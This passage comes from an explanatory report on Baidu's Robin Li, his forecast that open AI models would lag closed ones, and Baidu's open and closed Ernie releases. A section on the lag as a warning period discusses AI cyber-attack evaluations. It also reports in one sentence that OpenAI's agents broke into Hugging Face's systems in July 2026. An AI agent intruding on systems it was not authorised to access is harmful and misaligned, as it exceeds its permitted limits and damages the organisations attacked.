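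Distillation has limits. The Decoder suggests distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so much worse than American models at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws. If closed models refuse to write exploits, a model distilled from them has few examples to learn from.

China's rules look less threatening to open models. On 16 October 2026, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, but the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*.

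Companies are moving both toward and away from openness. Meta, the owner of Llama, released Muse Spark in April 2026 only as a closed model, while Mozilla reports that a major American developer returned to open releases that summer. Interconnects expects Chinese open developers to have trouble raising money first, perhaps before the end of 2026, and the effect on their models to appear three to nine months later. Li made a similar argument about money, and such funding trouble is the most likely way for his forecast to come true late.

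### The lag as a warning period

Governments have come to rely on the gap Li described between open and closed models, though he was not arguing about safety. The owner of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded an open model's weights, nobody can recall them, and users can strip out the safeguards. If closed models gain a dangerous ability first, people get some time to prepare before anyone can download a model that has it.

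UK AISI calls this "preparation time" for people who defend computer networks. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, made a broader version of the argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She calls the interval an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments to use it to strengthen society's defences, because she doubts they can stop AI abilities from spreading. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* recommended that the government monitor open models rather than restrict them. The recommendation did not rest on the lag alone, but monitoring is safer when there is some warning.

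For this purpose, months are the right unit for measuring the lag, whatever the ratio. A hospital that needs six months to replace its old software needs that long however good the newest closed model is. It should also plan for the shortest likely lag in the relevant ability, not the average across many benchmarks. Axios reports that, until Kimi K3 arrived, American policymakers took comfort in estimates that China as a whole was six to 12 months behind.

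On hacking, that comfort was partly justified. UK AISI and CAISI, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), gave the model 41 known faults in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 faults. But in one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so this was easier than a real attack.

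People also disagree about whether defenders can use the time. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, and Delangue argues that the tools that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, who works on AI risk, calls this overstated, saying that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way criminals can. He doesn't want developers to release dangerous abilities openly at all.

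American policy has so far stayed closer to Delangue's position. Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. The White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing models' hacking abilities reportedly covers only closed models and leaves out open ones, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

Work that Epoch AI published in October 2026 gives Papadatos some support. The open model GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Defenders who use the warning period to find and fix faults may therefore also help attackers if they publish a fix before users receive it.

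## Why did Baidu release Ernie 4.5 openly, and did Li change his mind?

Li said Baidu opened Ernie 4.5 because DeepSeek had shown that people adopt a model faster when they can download it. Ernie had also lost its early lead among Chinese chatbots, which gave Baidu a more pressing reason. So Li changed his mind about how openness affects a model's popularity. But in his main speeches and interviews from February 2025 to November 2026, he never withdrew his forecast that open models would fall further and further behind.

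### From Dubai to the earnings call

On 11 February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Li said at the World Governments Summit in Dubai that "open source can help you get more attention", because curious people try the model and the technology spreads faster. Zhang reports in *'Innovation Can't Be Planned,' Baidu's Robin Li Says* that Li presented this as something "they" had learned, apparently meaning DeepSeek.

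Baidu had announced that it would open Ernie 4.5 from 30 June, and a week later, on an earnings call on 18 February, an analyst asked why. Li replied that Baidu, too, had learned from DeepSeek that "open sourcing the best models can greatly help adoption". *Baidu Says to Open-Source Best Model Ernie 4.5* (Li Dan, 2025) also quotes him as saying that "deep confidence in our technology leadership" lay behind the decision.

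The point about adoption contradicts Li's reason for keeping Ernie closed in April 2024, which was that one more open model from Baidu would make little difference. His talk of leadership is harder to believe. Zhang puts Ernie Bot's monthly users at about 12 million at the time, fewer than ByteDance's Doubao or Moonshot's Kimi had. (The 200 million users that Baidu claimed in April 2024 were presumably everyone who had ever signed up.) The day after the Dubai talk, Baidu's shares fell by as much as 3%. According to Lim (2025), in *Baidu CEO defends heavy AI investments as competition heats up*, The Information had reported that Apple was struggling to get Baidu's model to work on iPhones and was considering Alibaba and others.

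Baidu's cloud revenue grew by 26% in the last quarter of 2024, while its advertising revenue fell by 7%. An open Ernie could help the cloud business even if nobody paid for the model itself, because some people who tried it might rent Baidu's computers to run it. Alibaba had the same hope for Qwen.

Baidu also said Ernie handled about 1.65 billion calls a day in December 2024, so the 6 billion in the September transcript was almost certainly an error.

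### DeepSeek in Baidu's products

Baidu used another company's open model before releasing its own. Fortune reported that by mid-March 2025, Baidu had built R1 into its search engine, its most important product. That same month, Baidu launched Ernie 4.5 and X1, a reasoning model that worked much like R1, and made both free to users of its chatbot.

Li was much less polite about DeepSeek on 25 April, at that year's Create conference. *Baidu cuts AI costs, takes swipe at DeepSeek's 'slow and expensive' model* (Chang and Chen, 2025) cites Chinese reports of his keynote. He credited DeepSeek with advancing AI applications, but complained that its model handled only text, often produced false information, and was slower and more expensive than other leading Chinese models.

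The first two complaints have little to do with openness. DeepSeek trained R1 on text, and a closed model trained the same way would have had the same limits. R1's weak score on short factual questions gives the second complaint some support, though.

The complaint about cost sounds more like Li's argument from 2024. He made it while launching Ernie 4.5 Turbo, an improved closed model, at 0.8 yuan ($0.11) per million input tokens and 3.2 yuan per million output tokens. Baidu said this was 40% of the price of DeepSeek's V3. Baidu's X1 Turbo cost about a quarter as much as DeepSeek's R1. But Baidu had just cut the price of 4.5 Turbo by 80%, so the price may reflect its wish for customers more than its costs.

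### What Baidu released in June 2025

Baidu published Ernie 4.5 on schedule on 30 June. TechNode (2025) counted ten models. These were really five, each in a base version and a version with further training:

| Type | Total parameters | Parameters used per token |
|---|---|---|
| Text and images | 424 billion | 47 billion |
| Text | 300 billion | 47 billion |
| Text and images | 28 billion | 3 billion |
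| Text | 21 billion | 3 billion |
| Text | 0.3 billion | all |

All but the smallest Ernie 4.5 models are mixtures of experts. In the models that handle images, Baidu used some separate parameters for text and images and some shared ones, so that training on images would not make the model worse at language.

Baidu released the models under Apache 2.0, a standard free-software licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, including for profit, as long as they keep the legal notices. Unlike Llama 2's licence, it makes no exception for very large companies. Baidu did not publish the training data, so Ernie 4.5 is only partly open by Zheng and Li's definition.

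Baidu compared the base version of its 300-billion-parameter text model with DeepSeek's V3 base model, which has more than twice as many parameters in total but uses fewer for each token. According to The Decoder, Ernie did better on 22 of 28 benchmarks. V3 was already six months old, and Baidu published no comparison with R1 or with the leading closed models, such as OpenAI's o3.

There is little independent evidence. Baidu's Hugging Face page for the model, *ERNIE-4.5-300B-A47B-PT*, links to a leaderboard that lists the model at 78.4% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The score is respectable, but one exam can't confirm 22 wins, and leaderboards like this often accept developers' own figures.

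### Reactions and downloads

Analysts treated the release as a big change. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia called it a major surprise and said DeepSeek had proved that open models could be as competitive and reliable as closed ones. Alec Strasmore, an AI consultant, called it "a declaration of war on pricing". SiliconANGLE's *China's Baidu declares war on OpenAI and others* (2025) reports both reactions, along with a suggestion that Baidu might get around American sanctions by drawing on contributors around the world. This is doubtful, because contributors can improve the software that runs a model but can't supply the chips Baidu needs to train the next one.

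Baidu's decision to open Ernie was a surprise, but the company already had a history with open source. TechTarget's *Baidu makes foundation model Ernie 4.5 open source* pointed out that Baidu had long given away PaddlePaddle, its software for building AI models.

If Li was right about adoption, people should have started using Ernie. In March 2026, Baidu's *ERNIE 4.5* page on Hugging Face, which lists the whole family, showed about 125,000 downloads a month. Three versions of the 21- and 28-billion-parameter models accounted for about 90% of these, while all versions of the two largest models together had fewer than 900.

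One reason is probably hardware. Baidu's instructions for the 300-billion-parameter model specify 16 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or eight if the user rounds the weights. At $2 per chip per hour, eight chips cost $384 a day even if nobody uses the model. Li described this problem with idle chips in 2024. Baidu also offered versions with much coarser rounding that need fewer chips, but hardly anyone downloaded those either.

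Download counts are a poor measure of use, because a hosting company can download a model once and serve thousands of customers, and Chinese developers may get Ernie from other sites. Still, these numbers are low for models meant to attract attention. In July 2026, a year after the release, 任 (2026) wrote in *转向B端、启用孙天祥，百度AI还剩几张底牌？* that people comparing Chinese AI products talked about DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3, Qwen and Doubao, and rarely mentioned Ernie. Openness may have helped DeepSeek so much because its model was also among the best available.

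### What stayed closed

On the February earnings call, Li said Ernie 4.5 would be Baidu's best model ever. By the time Baidu released the weights, it was already selling an improved version, 4.5 Turbo, which it kept closed along with X1.

Baidu divided its models in a similar way that November. It opened a small, 28-billion-parameter model for reasoning about images and kept its new flagship, Ernie 5.0, closed. Ernie 5.0 had 2.4 trillion parameters, according to *Baidu's Multimodal Bids*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In Baidu's own tests of image and document tasks, it matched or beat GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But on LM Arena, the site formerly called Chatbot Arena, it ranked below Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from Moonshot. In February 2026, Baidu published a paper on Ernie 5.0's design, Wang's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report*, but not the model's weights.

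| Model | Launched | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 | March 2025 | open since 30 June 2025 |
| Ernie X1 | March 2025 | closed |
| Ernie 4.5 Turbo, X1 Turbo | April 2025 | closed |
| Ernie 4.5 small image-reasoning model | November 2025 | open |
| Ernie 5.0 | November 2025 | closed |
| Ernie 5.1 | May 2026 | closed |
| Ernie 5.5 Flash Base | 5 November 2026 | open |
| Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview | 11 November 2026 | open since 24 November 2026 |

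The table counts a model as closed if Baidu does not offer it on Hugging Face. Baidu's November 2026 page there, *ERNIE-5.5-Flash*, lists the company's open collections, and none is for X1, 5.0 or 5.1.

### Ernie 5.5 Flash

The November 2026 release went further than the earlier ones. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model that uses 14 billion of its 280 billion parameters per token. Baidu published the model straight after its first, general training, so it is a starting point for other developers rather than a finished chatbot. In Baidu's tests, it beat the base version of DeepSeek's V4 Flash at programming but did slightly worse on factual questions. It also scored 78.4% on MMLU-Pro, matching the fully trained Ernie 4.5 with 300 billion parameters while doing less than a third as much calculation per token.

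Baidu says it hopes to spare developers the cost of training a large model from scratch. In 2023, when Baidu's own model was still closed, Li had complained that such training was wasteful.

Baidu also benefited from DeepSeek's openness when designing Flash Base, which combines several methods to process long documents with less computation. DeepSeek had introduced two of them in its own open models. One stores a compressed record of earlier text, and the other picks out the most relevant earlier tokens instead of attending to all of them. Baidu built on these methods and published some improvements of its own, which is the kind of shared work that Li had said open models lack.

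ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026) called the release a decisive change of strategy and said Li used to describe open-source AI as a "wealth trap". This may be a loose translation of the slang that TMTPost translated as "intellectual tax", and it is no more reliable as a record of Li's own wording.

Baidu soon followed with Flash Preview, the version with further training that it had promised. The company began selling access to it through its cloud service on 11 November, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens API access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026). It released the weights 13 days later, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026). With Ernie 4.5, Baidu had taken more than three months to go from selling access to releasing the weights. Flash Preview has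 the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Flash Base has a licence that Baidu wrote itself, according to the software directory TrustList's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026).

Flash Preview is only about an eighth the size of Ernie 5.0. Baidu also launched two specialised Ernie models on 12 November, one for search and one for video, both available only through its paid interface.

### Did Li give up the forecast?

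Li came closest to discussing the question in a November 2025 interview with TIME, which Campbell (2026) published as *Baidu’s Robin Li on China’s Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society*. Campbell told him that Baidu "proudly embraces" open source and asked why that was best. Li repeated that opening a model gets it more attention, then added, "I don't think open source is the key for value creation." He also repeated his old complaint about the term, saying "open weight" was more exact.

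Li said the best model is whichever one suits the application, which could be "a very small model, open source" or a large, expensive, closed one. He was only giving examples, but they match what Baidu did that same month with its small image model and Ernie 5.0. They also fit what he had told his staff in April 2024, that open models are often small.

In the same interview, Li said that no model would be better than all others at everything. This weakens his forecast a little, because if different models lead at different tasks, anyone who says open models are falling behind has to say at which tasks. But Li did not draw that conclusion himself.

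He did not revisit the forecast at Baidu World in November 2026 either, judging by the main press reports. China Science Daily (2026) quotes him as saying that large models were developing along two paths, one towards greater intelligence and the other towards practical use, and that Baidu would pursue both. 新华网's report on the launch of Flash Preview at the event includes no remark from him about open models catching up. He also told a story there about outdated fine-tuned models, to make a point about management.

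So the idea that Li gave up the forecast rests on what Baidu did rather than on anything he said. A company that believed open models were bound to fall behind might still release its older or smaller models, and until November 2026 those were mostly what Baidu released. Flash Preview is harder to explain this way because Baidu released it openly within two weeks of launching it. But Baidu has kept its largest models closed, so its releases do not show that Li now expects open models to keep up.

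Li seems to have changed his mind only about adoption. His answers in Dubai, on the earnings call and to TIME were all about attention and use, and he could consistently believe that open models spread faster and that closed ones will stay ahead.

Li probably came round to this view when he did more because of competition than because of a new theory of open source. The argument about adoption was not new, because Alibaba was already giving away Qwen models before his 2024 speeches, but Baidu's position had changed. By June 2025, SiliconANGLE reported, Ernie had 23 million monthly users, compared with Doubao's 83 million. Ernie also had 18% of the market for paid access by developers, compared with DeepSeek's 34%. Ernie's user count was nearly twice the February figure, though the two numbers may not be comparable, but Baidu was losing ground to faster-growing rivals. It responded by making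 its chatbot free, cutting its prices, adding R1 to its search engine and releasing Ernie openly.
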